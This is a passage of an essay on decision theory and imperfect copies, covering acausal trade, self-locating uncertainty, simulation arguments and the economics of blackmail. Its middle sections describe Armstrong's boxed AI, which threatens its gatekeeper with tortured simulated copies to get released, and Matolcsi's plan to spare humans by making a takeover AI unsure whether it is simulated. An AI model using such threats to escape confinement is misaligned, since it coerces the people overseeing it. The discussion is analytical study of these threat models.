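The case for treating another agent's choice as tied to one's own is strongest for perfect twins. Suppose the players in the replica version of the prisoner's dilemma are two copies of a deterministic computer program, far apart but with exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself. Barring a malfunction, they will do the same thing. They couldn't write different words on their whiteboards even if someone offered them a fortune. Each will therefore get either $1,000,000, if both send, or $1,000, if both keep.

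If the copying introduced a few errors, or one twin saw a red hat and the other a blue one, their drawings would probably soon diverge, since what someone draws depends on many details about them. Their choices about the money could still match, because that choice may depend on only a few considerations. They need to share only the reasoning that settles the choice, so even two strangers may make the same move for the same reason if they recognise the same simple game and do the same arithmetic.

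It is therefore hard to judge a copy by how much of the original it preserves. A difference in hat colour probably doesn't matter, but it might matter if only one twin sees a signal light that means the other has already chosen. Some people who would otherwise have sent the money would then conclude that they might as well keep it. A tiny difference in input could thus break the match, while large differences in memory or personality might leave it intact.

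How detailed a model must be also depends on the stakes. Someone playing with toy money might choose on a whim, or by the number of letters in the last sentence they thought of, and only an extremely detailed model could predict that choice. When the money is real, people have reasons for their choices, and a much coarser model may predict them well. Someone considering a real deal needs to know how accurate the model is under real incentives, and its record in trial runs may be a poor guide.

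A practical example came up in the comments on Schwarz's post. An aircraft has three identical autopilots and follows the majority, in case a cosmic ray corrupts one of them. Schwarz considered a version with three human pilots who work from the same data but need not be clones. Each votes to fly on or divert. A single vote matters only if the other two disagree, and disagreement suggests that something is wrong, so diverting is then better. Under CDT, it therefore seems that all three should divert on every flight. Under EDT, they should fly on, which Schwarz agreed was intuitively right if the risk is small. The case requires only that the pilots reason similarly enough, and Schwarz noted that it seemed relatively easy to set up. Although he defends CDT, he called the case perplexing at first glance.

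Soares and Levinstein say that an FDT agent's output should still vary with the output of a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent. But they acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of similarity between algorithms, or of how to reason about an algorithm producing an output that it doesn't actually produce. They leave both to future work because the right answer seems clear in the cases they discuss.

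One way to fill the gap is to break the model's accuracy down into cases. Suppose the rough copy follows a person's reasoning correctly 60% of the time and is otherwise no better than a coin toss. It will be right 80% of the time, and its whole D of 0.6 comes from shared computation, so FDT and EDT both recommend paying. But suppose it follows the reasoning only 10% of the time and gets the rest of its accuracy from traits. It could still be right 80% of the time, but shared computation would contribute only 0.1 to D, less than the 0.2 required for the $200 deal, so FDT would recommend refusing. EDT would still recommend paying if enough of the remaining correlation persisted given the person's self-knowledge.

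A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) would need to know both how accurate a model is and where its accuracy comes from. They would also need a way to tell whether a copy is following a person's reasoning or merely reaching the same answer.

### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether a predictor runs the same algorithm as a person. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign when the first doesn't and omits it when the first does. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. The foreign calculator's internal workings are the same in both cases, so they can't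 determine which algorithm it runs. By the same reasoning, whether a predictor runs a person's algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor.

In a trade, the partner's behavior limits how its model's output can be interpreted. If the partner delivers the benefit whenever its model ends up in a particular state, then for the purposes of the trade that state is a forecast that the person will do their part. This settles what the output means, but it doesn't show that the model reached the output in the same way as the person.

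MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms, because there are many ways to match its states to the steps of a program. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, imagining the algorithm giving a different output would mean imagining a different economy. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence, but he thinks other theories need facts about computation too, for instance to explain which physical processes involve suffering. He also suggests treating logical dependence as a matter of judgement, as many people treat prior probabilities, though he grants that less indeterminacy is better.

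Simulation is hard to define formally. If a definition required only matching outputs, a lucky guess would count as a simulation. A more promising definition treats both the program and a piece of the world as networks of parts that affect each other. The piece of the world simulates the program if their parts can be matched so that every change to the program corresponds to a change in the world with the same results. This definition may be too broad, since a large and varied enough piece of the world probably contains a network of the right shape somewhere.

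The definition can also be too strict. Suppose a team of clerks runs a program by moving heavy stones around a raised platform. A second team runs a different program, chosen because its stones always keep the platform level. The first team is clearly running its program, but the definition doesn't count it as doing so, because moving a single stone to represent a change in that program would tip the platform over and end the calculation.

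If the definition allows new machinery to appear whenever a change requires it, such as extra supports that hold the platform up when someone moves a stone, then even empty air runs the program. One can match each change to a situation in which a computer suddenly appears in the air. Requiring each state to mean the same thing in the changed and unchanged cases rules out the air, but may also rule out the clerks. And if the clerks check each other's work, they will put the stone back. Changing every record and calculation of the stone's position at once could prevent this, but then finding one copy of a program requires finding nearly all the copies that interact with it.

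These definitions apply to exact simulation of a known program, and nobody has such a simulation of a human being. A definition for approximate simulation would also have to specify how many mismatches are allowed and which ones matter.

Schwarz's objection, unlike MacAskill's, would stand even if everyone agreed about which processes run a person's algorithm. FDT requires the person to imagine a mathematical function giving an output that it does not give. That assumption leads to a contradiction, and in mathematics everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT recommended two boxes, it would follow both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for working out probabilities under such an assumption. He wonders why they don't have the agent suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent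 who chooses A in this problem".

Demski concedes that the difficulty would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. CDT also needs someone to supply the causal structure of a problem. And an agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it will do, which makes its other options logically impossible under any theory. He may be right about such programs, but his argument doesn't help a person decide how much weight to give a rough copy of themselves.

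Schwarz also thinks the assumption is too broad, because it concerns what FDT recommends to everyone who follows it. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children.

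In 2022, a commenter named James objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, because the son's existence depends on what FDT recommends in a way that the father's did not. James argued that this difference removes the link between their decisions. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that the choices were the same, and asked for a proper calculation instead of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". Father and son are much like a person and a rough copy, because they follow the same theory in similar situations that may differ in one important respect. Neither James nor Schwarz had a rule for how much the two decisions still depend on each other given that difference.

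### Whether advice should change abruptly when a copy stops being perfect

MacAskill argues that a tiny physical change must at some point reverse FDT's advice, which he finds implausible. In his example, a physical process affects both whether people take one box and whether the closed box contains money. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor reasoning about the agent, FDT switches at some point to recommending one box.

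Demski replied that every theory has switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can reverse the advice. This is true, but such switches happen when two options are almost equally good, so being slightly wrong about where the switch falls loses very little value. If logical dependence were all or nothing, however, the result of paying for a follower of FDT facing a model with 80% accuracy would jump from a $400 gain to a $200 loss in a single step.

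Uncertainty about the dependence can smooth this out. Someone who assigns probability q to the model's whole D coming from shared computation expects to gain 600q − 200 dollars by paying, so they should pay if q is more than a third. As the copy gets worse, q can fall gradually. But this assumes that there is a fact about whether the computation is shared, or at least a reasonable way to choose q, which MacAskill denies.

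Participants in online discussions of Newcomb's problem disagree about whether perfect copies are a special case. Some hold that a perfect predictor is the limit of increasingly accurate ones, so the right response to a nearly perfect predictor must be close to the right response to a perfect one. Others think the response should depend on how the predictor works and how much the person cares about copies of themselves. On this view, the right response changes abruptly only if the person's concern for copies changes abruptly when the copies stop being perfect, and an abrupt change in the response is no more objectionable than one in the concern.

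The limit view is more plausible for acausal trade, where a person usually wants the benefit for its own sake and not for the sake of a copy. If a model follows the person's reasoning 98% of the time and guesses between two options the rest of the time, it is right 99% of the time, and there is no reason to treat it very differently from a perfect one. This assumes that the errors are random. If the model is wrong mostly about people who think things over, someone who knows they are such a person can't rely on the 99% figure.

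## Whether you might be the simulation

Agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) disregard a forecast because nothing they do now can change it. This assumes they know they are the original and not the predictor's model. If the predictor runs a copy that can't tell itself from the original, neither knows which it is. This is self-locating uncertainty, in which an agent can know every relevant fact about the world and still not know which of several indistinguishable observers it is.

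*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies this to Newcomb's problem. If the agent is the copy, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If the agent is the original, leaving the open box costs $1,000. An agent with a credence (degree of belief) of one half in each possibility expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, more from taking only the closed box than from taking both. This gain comes from the causal effects of the choice, so CDT recommends taking only the closed box.

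If s is your credence that you are the copy, a deal that costs c and returns g is worth taking under CDT when s × g > (1 − s) × c. This requires s to exceed about 0.1% in Newcomb's problem and one sixth for a deal that costs $200 and returns $1,000.

The calculation also assumes that the copy cares what happens to the original, since only the original will spend the million. A selfish copy that expects the predictor to switch it off after the choice has no reason to prefer one act over the other. A threat to harm the copies themselves does not depend on this assumption.

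### The boxed AI

Stuart Armstrong described such a threat in February 2010. An AI confined to a computer talks to its gatekeeper, Dave, through a text terminal. It tells him that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. So far the threat works only if Dave cares about the copies, and he can reply that he doesn't.

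The AI then adds that it will start every copy in Dave's situation of five minutes ago, reproduce his experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it. It asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. This gives Dave a selfish reason to worry, because each copy remembers his life, sees the same terminal and reads the same threat. If he is a copy, refusing causes his own torture, while agreeing releases nothing, because a copy has no access to the real lock. If he is the original, agreeing lets a hostile AI out and refusing does him no harm.

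Dave's credence in being a copy depends on how many there are and how well they match him. Let N be the number of copies and f the share whose experience matches his. If every matching observer counts equally, his credence in being simulated is

fN/(fN + 1).

The odds that he is a copy are therefore fN to 1. If H is the harm of the torture and L is what he loses by releasing the AI, a follower of CDT releases it when fN × H > L.

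A large number of copies can offset poor fidelity. If there are a million perfect copies of Dave, he should be almost certain that he is simulated. If there are a million copies but only one in a million matches, fN is 1 and his credence that he is simulated is still one half. With a thousand copies of that quality, his credence falls to about 0.1%.

The philosopher Adam Elga defends this equal counting. In his example, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

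Making more copies can make up for poor fidelity only if the copies differ in their errors. If the AI wrongly believes that Dave grew up by the sea and gives every copy memories of a beach, f is zero however many copies it makes. The AI could vary its guesses. For 20 independent yes-or-no facts that it doesn't know, about one copy in a million would get them all right by chance. For 40 such facts, it would need about a trillion copies to expect one match. Dave can recall far more than 40 facts that an AI wouldn't know if it knew him only from typed conversation.

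The formula also assumes that the real gatekeeper has the experiences Dave is having now. If Dave drops this assumption, as he may have to, poor copies can be as worrying as good ones.

Other simulators affect the odds too. Suppose Dave credibly arranges for a friendly AI to create M matching copies of him later and give a benefit worth R to each copy that refuses to release the boxed AI. Releasing it is then better only if fN × H > L + M × R. To decide, Dave would need to consider everyone who might simulate him in this position and what each would reward, as well as the boxed AI's count.

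### A copy that may not exist

The boxed AI tells Dave about the copies, but in acausal trade nobody tells a person whether a distant partner runs a copy of them or predicts them some other way. Cooper and colleagues model this uncertainty with a Newcomb predictor that is 75% accurate. The predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the closed box at random; if it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Calculated in advance, the expected payoff is $750,000 for a policy of taking one box and $251,000 for a policy of taking both.

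The agent's credence in being the simulation is disputed. The case resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" say that finding oneself in the problem is no evidence about the coin, since at least one agent faces the problem either way. They split the one-half probability of tails equally between the original and the simulation, so the credence in being simulated is one quarter. "Thirders" weight each possibility by the expected number of agents in it, which makes the credence one third. Both groups recommend taking one box in this case.

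When a deal is less generous, whether to pay can depend on whether you are a thirder or a halfer. Suppose a partner runs an exact copy of the person with probability q and otherwise makes a forecast unrelated to the person's choice. The model's discrimination D is then q. A thirder's credence in being the copy is q/(1 + q), or odds of q to 1, so paying is worthwhile when q > c/g, which is also EDT's threshold. A halfer's credence is q/2. For the $200 deal, q has to exceed 0.2 for a thirder and one third for a halfer. If D is 0.3, someone who follows CDT should therefore pay if they are a thirder and refuse if they are a halfer.

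The same dispute arises when the boxed AI's copies are unreliable. If it makes a million copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of matching Dave, there is about a 37% chance that none of them does. A thirder's credence in being a copy is still one half, because the expected number of matches is one, while a halfer's is about 37%.

Some philosophers doubt that such questions have a right answer. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that credences purely about which observer one is are not objective enough to be used like ordinary probabilities in scientific reasoning, and that this may undermine some reasoning about whether we live in a simulation. On this view, fN/(fN + 1) may be only one way for Dave to divide his belief, not the credence his evidence requires.

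### Models too crude to be anyone

This reason for acting requires more of a model than FDT's does. For FDT, a coarse model can be enough if its output depends logically on the person's choice, but such a model might have no sight, memories or experiences. A person who is plainly having experiences could then conclude that they are not the model, and their choice would cause only the ordinary effects of the act.

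The table compares four models a partner might use. The CDT verdicts assume that the person cares about the outcome and that the stakes are large enough.

| Model | Output depends on the person's reasoning | The person might be it | Reason to act under CDT | Reason to act under FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy in a matching scene | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coarse model without experiences | Yes | No | No | Yes |
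| Full copy in a visibly different scene | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |
| Trait reader | No | No | No | No |

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a coarse model that has no experiences, and a person reasons, "I have experiences, so I am not the model, so I should take both boxes." If the model follows the same steps, it reaches the same conclusion, even though its first step is false, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty. The person is right about not being the model but gets only $1,000. Someone who ignored the difference and took only the closed box would have received $1,000,000.

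Even a trivial difference in experience can have this effect. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours. Each twin can see that she isn't the other, so a follower of CDT who considers only observers with matching experiences will defect. For the same reason, a simulator that wants a follower of CDT to cooperate has to copy even details that don't affect the forecast.

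Cooper and colleagues suggest that the standard could be lower. Perhaps an agent deciding whether it might be some entity should consider only how that entity behaves or functions. Since a perfect prediction always matches the agent's act, the agent might then treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself, even if the predictor never simulated anyone. But a prediction that matches one choice has very little functional similarity to the agent. Notes on a predictor's scratch paper could match that choice too, and it is hard to take seriously the possibility of being those notes.

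Researchers have discussed online whether a theory of logical dependence would also settle who one might be. One approach first works out what else changes when a decision procedure gives a different output, and the answer to the question of self-location follows from that. Another first works out which instances of the procedure one might be, which may in turn explain the dependence between their choices. One participant, who had become more optimistic about the second approach, thought a decision theory should not simply assume an account of consciousness. He could not see what else would settle which processes count as instances of a person.

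This participant's proposal would remove the gap between the first two rows of the table, because any process whose output depended on the person's choice in the right way would count as an instance of the person. It would also make facts about consciousness depend on the theory of logical dependence, which is unfinished. The gap remains if experience requires more than the right output, such as a detailed inner life or a particular kind of physical process. A predictor that wants to influence a follower of CDT then has to build something much closer to a mind than it needs for an accurate forecast.

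### When CDT recovers the best policy

Cooper and colleagues also ask whether the trick works for agents who are similar but not identical. They take the policy with the highest average payoff in advance, counting how other agents' behaviour varies with the agent's own. They then look for beliefs about location under which a CDT agent who expects to follow that policy has no reason to depart from it. When everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy, the best policy always passes this test if the agent assigns credences as a thirder does, as the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997.

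Their main example of an inexact copy is a pair of twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who face a prisoner's dilemma after a bank robbery. Theodora makes her choice twice, with her memory erased in between, and her cooperation counts only if she cooperates both times. Defecting always gains Dorothea 2. Theodora's full cooperation is worth 3 to her. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability

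1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora is not a copy of Dorothea, but this formula describes exactly what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each waking and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations and one original. As a thirder, she gives credence 6/7 to being one of the simulations.

Cooper and colleagues find three policies that CDT then permits. Dorothea can always defect, cooperate about 36% of the time, or cooperate about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best in advance, with an average payoff of about 2.19, compared with about 2.08 for always defecting. The 36% policy gives about 1.68 and is the worst of all possible policies. CDT permits constant defection because, if every other simulation defects, one that cooperates can't change the majority. So CDT with the right beliefs about location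 permits the best policy, but it sometimes permits worse ones too.

An exact simulation model of this kind exists only when the other agent's behaviour can arise from a finite number of independently sampled choices. The other agent's probability of each act must be a polynomial in the deciding agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. Many relations fail this test, including the one in a second version of the twins' case, where Theodora's probability of cooperating involves a square root. Cooper and colleagues approximate continuous relations of this sort by imagining more and more simulations, and the best policies for the approximate problems approach those for the real one.

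If the relation is also differentiable (smooth enough to have a well-defined rate of change), the agent no longer needs to believe that anyone is running a simulated copy of it. Instead, the more another process's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more credence the agent gives to being that process. Dorothea's different shoes no longer matter, and the best policy again passes the test.

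The method fails when the relation jumps, as when a partner delivers to people certain to pay but gives nothing to anyone with even a tiny chance of refusing. Cooper and colleagues prove that some problems with jumps have a single best policy that CDT rejects under every reasonable theory of self-location. They call a theory reasonable, roughly, if an agent following it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treats its own act as making that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that never occur.

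Their results also require the agent and its copies to randomise independently. A copy exact enough to reproduce the outcome of a person's mental coin toss would break this condition, because the two choices would match more often than their shared policy alone implies. A more accurate copy predicts the person better, but it can therefore make the method fail.

The credences in these models are also chosen partly for convenience. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation on each waking and ignored the result, her behaviour would be the same and CDT would permit the same three policies, but Dorothea's credence in being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. They show that a follower of CDT can consistently hold such beliefs, but not that Dorothea has evidence for them.

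### Simulated people with different lives

Huge numbers of simulated people might exist without any of them sharing a given person's observations. A simulator interested in human history might create a billion lives in which nobody has the same childhood, job and on-screen conversation as Dave. In that case, f would be close to zero under the formula for the boxed AI, and Dave could stop worrying.

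This reply works only if Dave already knows that the real gatekeeper has his memories. Suppose there is one real gatekeeper and a million simulated ones, each with a life drawn from the same range of possibilities, and one possible life in a billion would produce exactly Dave's memories. The expected number of simulated gatekeepers with those memories is only 0.001, but the real gatekeeper also had only a one-in-a-billion chance of having them. If Dave starts by treating himself as equally likely to be any of the 1,000,001 gatekeepers, the odds that he is simulated are still a million to one, because his memories are equally likely whether he is real or simulated.

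The objection is stronger when simulated lives differ systematically from real ones. If a simulator produces only famous people, or people whose surroundings dissolve when they look closely, an obscure person in a stable world has evidence of being real. The strength of Dave's evidence depends on how much more likely his observations are for a real person than for a simulated one, and their rarity alone doesn't determine that. Dave also has to ask whether a copy with the wrong memories could determine the forecast about the real gatekeeper. Even if he could be a crude copy, that copy may have little influence on what the original receives.

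Carlsmith's (2022) Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, *A Stranger Priority?*, examines simulation arguments more generally and distinguishes two kinds. The first relies on our standard picture of the world, and the second on a claim about what prior probabilities are reasonable for worlds with a similar structure. An argument of the first kind might be that people will probably run many simulations of lives like ours, so we are probably in one. Carlsmith considers such arguments flawed because they face counterexamples and take too narrow a view of what counts as knowing something.

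His second criticism applies to Dave. If knowledge and evidence include only how things seem from the inside, a copy has the same evidence as the original, and Dave can't use his memories to rule out being a copy. If evidence can also include facts about the world, the real Dave may have evidence that a copy lacks, such as having actually seen the lab, even though both would describe their experience in the same words. In that case, the formula for matching observers doesn't automatically follow. Dave can use arguments from prior probabilities without first trusting his picture of the world, but he must assign a prior probability to a simulated world like his, and people can disagree widely about that.

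In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) gives a new argument that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than at the ground level of reality, and considers how far the argument depends on this inward-looking view of evidence. Thomas nevertheless rejects the common idea that evidence of many simulations being run must raise the odds that we are in one. It raises them only if simulated people are more likely than real people to find such evidence. So a person who learns that a distant AI can run a trillion simulations can't put a trillion into the formula without first considering how likely they would be to learn this if they were real.

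### Whether a simulated AI could tell

In another version of the argument, humans run the simulation and the AI can't be sure whether it is inside. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines humans who have built a safe superintelligence and spread through space. They simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI and reward any simulated AI that takes over but spares the humans around it. An AI that has taken over the real Earth might then spare the real humans because it can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations.

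Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, had argued against several ideas of this kind. He argued that humans with present technology could not convince a superintelligence that they were simulating it. Matolcsi agrees, but says the relevant contest is between a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies and a "young" AI, just clever enough to take over one planet. The simulators could tamper with the AI's sensors and even its thinking. If computer simulations weren't good enough, they could use physical planets under artificial skies.

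To earn the reward, the young AI must also commit to sparing the humans before it becomes clever enough to see through the deception. Matolcsi's simulators treat any attempt to test whether the world is real as a failure to cooperate. The simulation therefore only has to pass the checks the AI can make before it decides, which is a much lower standard than being indistinguishable from reality to any possible observer.

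Matolcsi finds it hard to imagine how a young AI could become confident that it is real, since the outside world might have different physics and unknown kinds of computer. This makes it hard to prove that a convincing simulation is impossible, but an AI that knows nothing about the outside world also can't be confident that anyone there can build one or wants to. One critic replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that fooling even a newly created superintelligence would be very hard, and that the possibility was a bad basis for deciding what to do.

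Soares's remarks suggest that indistinguishability is not his main objection. He grants that some copies of him probably exist in simulations, but he thinks they carry little weight compared with those in ordinary physical reality. So two people can agree that an AI couldn't tell the difference and still disagree about how seriously it should take the possibility of being simulated. Matolcsi expects the AI to become more confident that its surroundings are real as it explores more of the universe, because simulators would need to produce an ever larger world. By then, if the plan works, it will already have bound itself to leave the humans alone.

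An AI can also use the simulators' moral limits to tell that it is real. Matolcsi would refuse to create an AI that could never be glad to exist, so a permanently miserable AI that knew this could conclude that it was not in one of his simulations. He accepts that the simulated AIs might have to be conscious, because if simulators never created conscious AIs, a conscious AI could work out that it was real.

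He would prefer the humans in the simulations not to be conscious, though, or to be played by willing actors from outside. A human who knows she is conscious therefore has some evidence, unavailable to the AI watching her, that she is not in the kind of simulation he proposes. People would have the same evidence if a predictor used only unconscious models of them. The predictor might still forecast their choices very accurately, but a follower of CDT who knew its methods would have no reason to worry about being one of its models.

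## How well a threatener must model its target

A threatener can use a model of a person in two ways. In an act-based threat, the threatener uses the model to choose whom to threaten, then decides whether to punish based on what the target actually does. In a forecast-based threat, the threatener cannot see what the target does, so it uses the model to predict who will refuse and punishes those people.

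Yudkowsky and Soares describe an act-based threat called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Her model of the target matters only until she starts the program, because after that the outcome depends on whether the target pays.

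The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* describes a forecast-based threat in which someone fills the universe with simulated observers who wonder whether to help create more observers like themselves. Those who answer no suffer a horrible fate. The punishment depends on the simulated observer's answer, regardless of what the person it resembles does.

Roko's imagined AI could make an act-based threat, since it would exist later in the same world and might find records of who had donated. A party that can't observe its target has to rely on forecasts. In *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a newcomer to LessWrong imagines an alien that uses a superintelligence to simulate other branches of the multiverse. The alien watches a simulated person and has many copies of them tortured if they don't do what it wants. But it wants the act done in a branch it can't see, so the simulation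 is only a forecast of what the original does there.

Let s be the chance that the model predicts yielding when the target would yield, and f the chance that it predicts yielding when the target would refuse. The model's discrimination is D = s − f. The target loses c by yielding and H if punished.

Under a forecast-based threat, someone who yields pays c and still suffers H with probability 1 − s, while someone who refuses suffers H with probability 1 − f. Yielding is better when D × H > c, as in any other deal. Under an act-based threat, someone who would yield pays c only if the threatener picks them, which happens with probability s. Someone who would refuse suffers H with probability f.

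The table gives the average costs when the punishment is 100 times as bad as yielding.

| Threat | Model | Cost of yielding | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-based | s = 90%, f = 10% | 11c | 90c |
| Forecast-based | Perfect | c | 100c |
| Act-based | s = 90%, f = 10% | 0.9c | 10c |
| Act-based | Perfect | c | 0 |

The effect of a better model on the target therefore depends on the type of threatener. A forecast-based threatener with a perfect model punishes every refuser, while an act-based one leaves refusers alone because it knows it would get nothing from them. All these figures assume that the threatener would carry out the punishment, which a target may have no good reason to believe.

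### When a threat pays

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, models blackmail as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He says threats are usually implausible because punishing the victim would harm the threatener or be irrational.

Suppose that a share q of the people it threatens give in. The threatener gains G from each of them and pays K to punish each of the others. An act-based threat pays when

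qG > (1 − q)K, or equivalently q > K/(G + K).

In Mechanical Blackmail, G is $1,000 and K is $1,000,000, so the blackmailer has to be more than 99.9% sure that the target will pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* has a similar case with less extreme stakes. A researcher can release a computer virus that will crash the market and cost him and an AI trading agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He breaks even if the chance of payment is 60%, but in the example he is very risk averse, so he releases the virus only when he is quite sure of being paid.

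It is hard to be sure that a particular person would yield when few people would. If ten people in 1,000 would yield, a model that flags 90% of yielders and 10% of refusers will flag nine yielders and 99 refusers, so only one in 12 of those flagged would yield. If the threatener gains G from each person who yields and loses K on each who refuses, threatening everyone flagged is worthwhile only if G exceeds 11K.

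*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) applies the same calculation to online fraud. A scammer's false positives are the people he spends effort on who never send money. If 1% of people are profitable targets, a scammer who attacks everyone needs to gain more than 99 times as much from each successful attack as a failed one costs him. Using the model in the example above to choose targets reduces this to 11 times.

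Reducing false alarms helps the threatener much more than finding the last few yielders. If the model caught all ten yielders but still flagged 10% of refusers, G would have to exceed 9.9K. If it still caught nine yielders but flagged only 1% of refusers, G would have to exceed only 1.1K.

A threatener can also reduce false alarms by attacking only the targets its existing model scores highly. Herley considers a scammer whose scoring system ranks a random profitable target above a random unprofitable one 90% of the time. If attacking everyone would just break even, a profit-maximising scammer attacks 81.8% of the profitable targets and 18.2% of the others. If even attacking everyone in the top 1% of scores wouldn't be profitable, he attacks about 5.2% of the profitable targets and 0.03% of the others. He then misses nearly all the people who would have paid, because he can't separate them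 from the rest cheaply enough.

Herley also points out that scammers learn to recognise good targets by finding many of them, which they can't do if good targets are too rare. A distant threatener is in a worse position, since it never finds out whether a real person gave in. It could practise on simulated people, but this would only teach it to recognise who would give in among the people it already knows how to simulate.

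Each simulation also reduces the threatener's payoff, as it does for the simulating player in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. If the threatener loses M for every person it models, including those it decides not to threaten, it loses 1,000M in the example, and G must exceed 11K + 111M. A very detailed simulation might reduce false alarms but raise M enough to make the threat unprofitable.

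A forecast-based threatener has committed itself to punishing refusers, so it can't save money by leaving them alone. With the 90% model, it would punish 891 refusers in the same population, plus one yielder by mistake. It gains G from each of the ten yielders, so it breaks even when G is 89.2K. With a perfect model, it would punish all 990 refusers, which raises the break-even point to 99K. Greater accuracy gives people a stronger reason to yield, but it helps the threatener only if enough refusers become yielders as a result.

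There is little evidence about how many people would yield. In the discussion of *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one commenter said that human psychology can't process acausal blackmail and that nobody changes their behaviour because of it. He had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for helping to create it, though neither had got the idea from Roko. This evidence is anecdotal. If one in 1,000 people would yield, instead of one in 100, the threatener with the 90% model would need G to exceed 111K.

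### When refusing pays

Under an act-based threat, refusing is the better policy when

f × H < s × c.

With s at 90% and a punishment 100 times as bad as yielding, refusing is better than yielding only if f is below 0.9%. The model in the table flags 10% of refusers, so a refuser loses 10c on average and a yielder loses 0.9c. If a threatener flagged only one refuser in 200, refusers would lose 0.5c on average and be better off than yielders. Refusal therefore protects people better when the threatener models them more accurately.

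Yudkowsky and Soares work through Mechanical Blackmail with an imperfect blackmailer. If the target would pay, it always gets the blackmail letter and loses $1,000. A target that refuses loses $1,000,000 if it gets the letter. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing loses $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. They say the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, but that figure must be a misprint for 0.11%, at which refusing loses $1,100 on average.

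The agent follows this policy even after the letter has arrived, when refusing will certainly cost her $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and EDT pay at that point, because paying costs only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. The refusal condition compares policies, so it helps only people who can stick to a policy.

How accurate the threatener must be for refusal to be the better policy also depends on how bad the punishment is compared with the demand. In the virus case, the trading agent would pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. If the researcher always threatens agents that would pay, refusing is better as long as he threatens fewer than two-thirds of those that would refuse, so refusers would do better even against a fairly careless researcher.

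The threatener's condition and the target's condition are connected. Let b be the base rate of yielders among everyone whom the threatener might pick. An act-based threat pays when b × s × G > (1 − b) × f × K. The two conditions can then be written as:

- The threat pays the threatener when s/f > (1 − b)K/(bG).
- Refusing pays the target when s/f > H/c.

If H/c is at most (1 − b)K/(bG), refusing is the better policy against any threat accurate enough to be profitable. When 1% of targets are yielders and G equals K, this holds for punishments up to 99 times as bad as yielding. When G is 11K, it holds only for punishments up to nine times as bad. In Mechanical Blackmail, K/G and H/c are both 1,000, so refusing is the better policy against any profitable blackmailer unless more than half of her possible targets would pay.

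Being choosier about targets also raises s/f. When Herley's scammer attacks 81.8% of profitable targets and 18.2% of others, s/f is only 4.5. In the poorer conditions, an equally good scoring system gives an s/f of about 179, because the scammer can't afford as many false alarms. That is high enough to make refusal worthwhile against a punishment 100 times as bad as yielding.

This protection fails if punishing people takes the threatener very few resources or if many people would yield. It also fails if the threatener doesn't care whether its threats leave it better off, or is bad at predicting whether they will.

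### Accurate and inaccurate blackmailers

In a LessWrong discussion, one participant claimed that rational agents can't be blackmailed by anyone who simulates them accurately, because the simulation would show that the agent would refuse and the blackmailer would see no point in making the threat. Someone asked whether this meant that blackmailers with inaccurate simulations could succeed. Another participant thought this was obvious, and imagined a stupid man with a big gun who assumes that everyone thinks as he does and would give in to blackmail. When someone refuses, the man gets angry and shoots them before thinking about the consequences.

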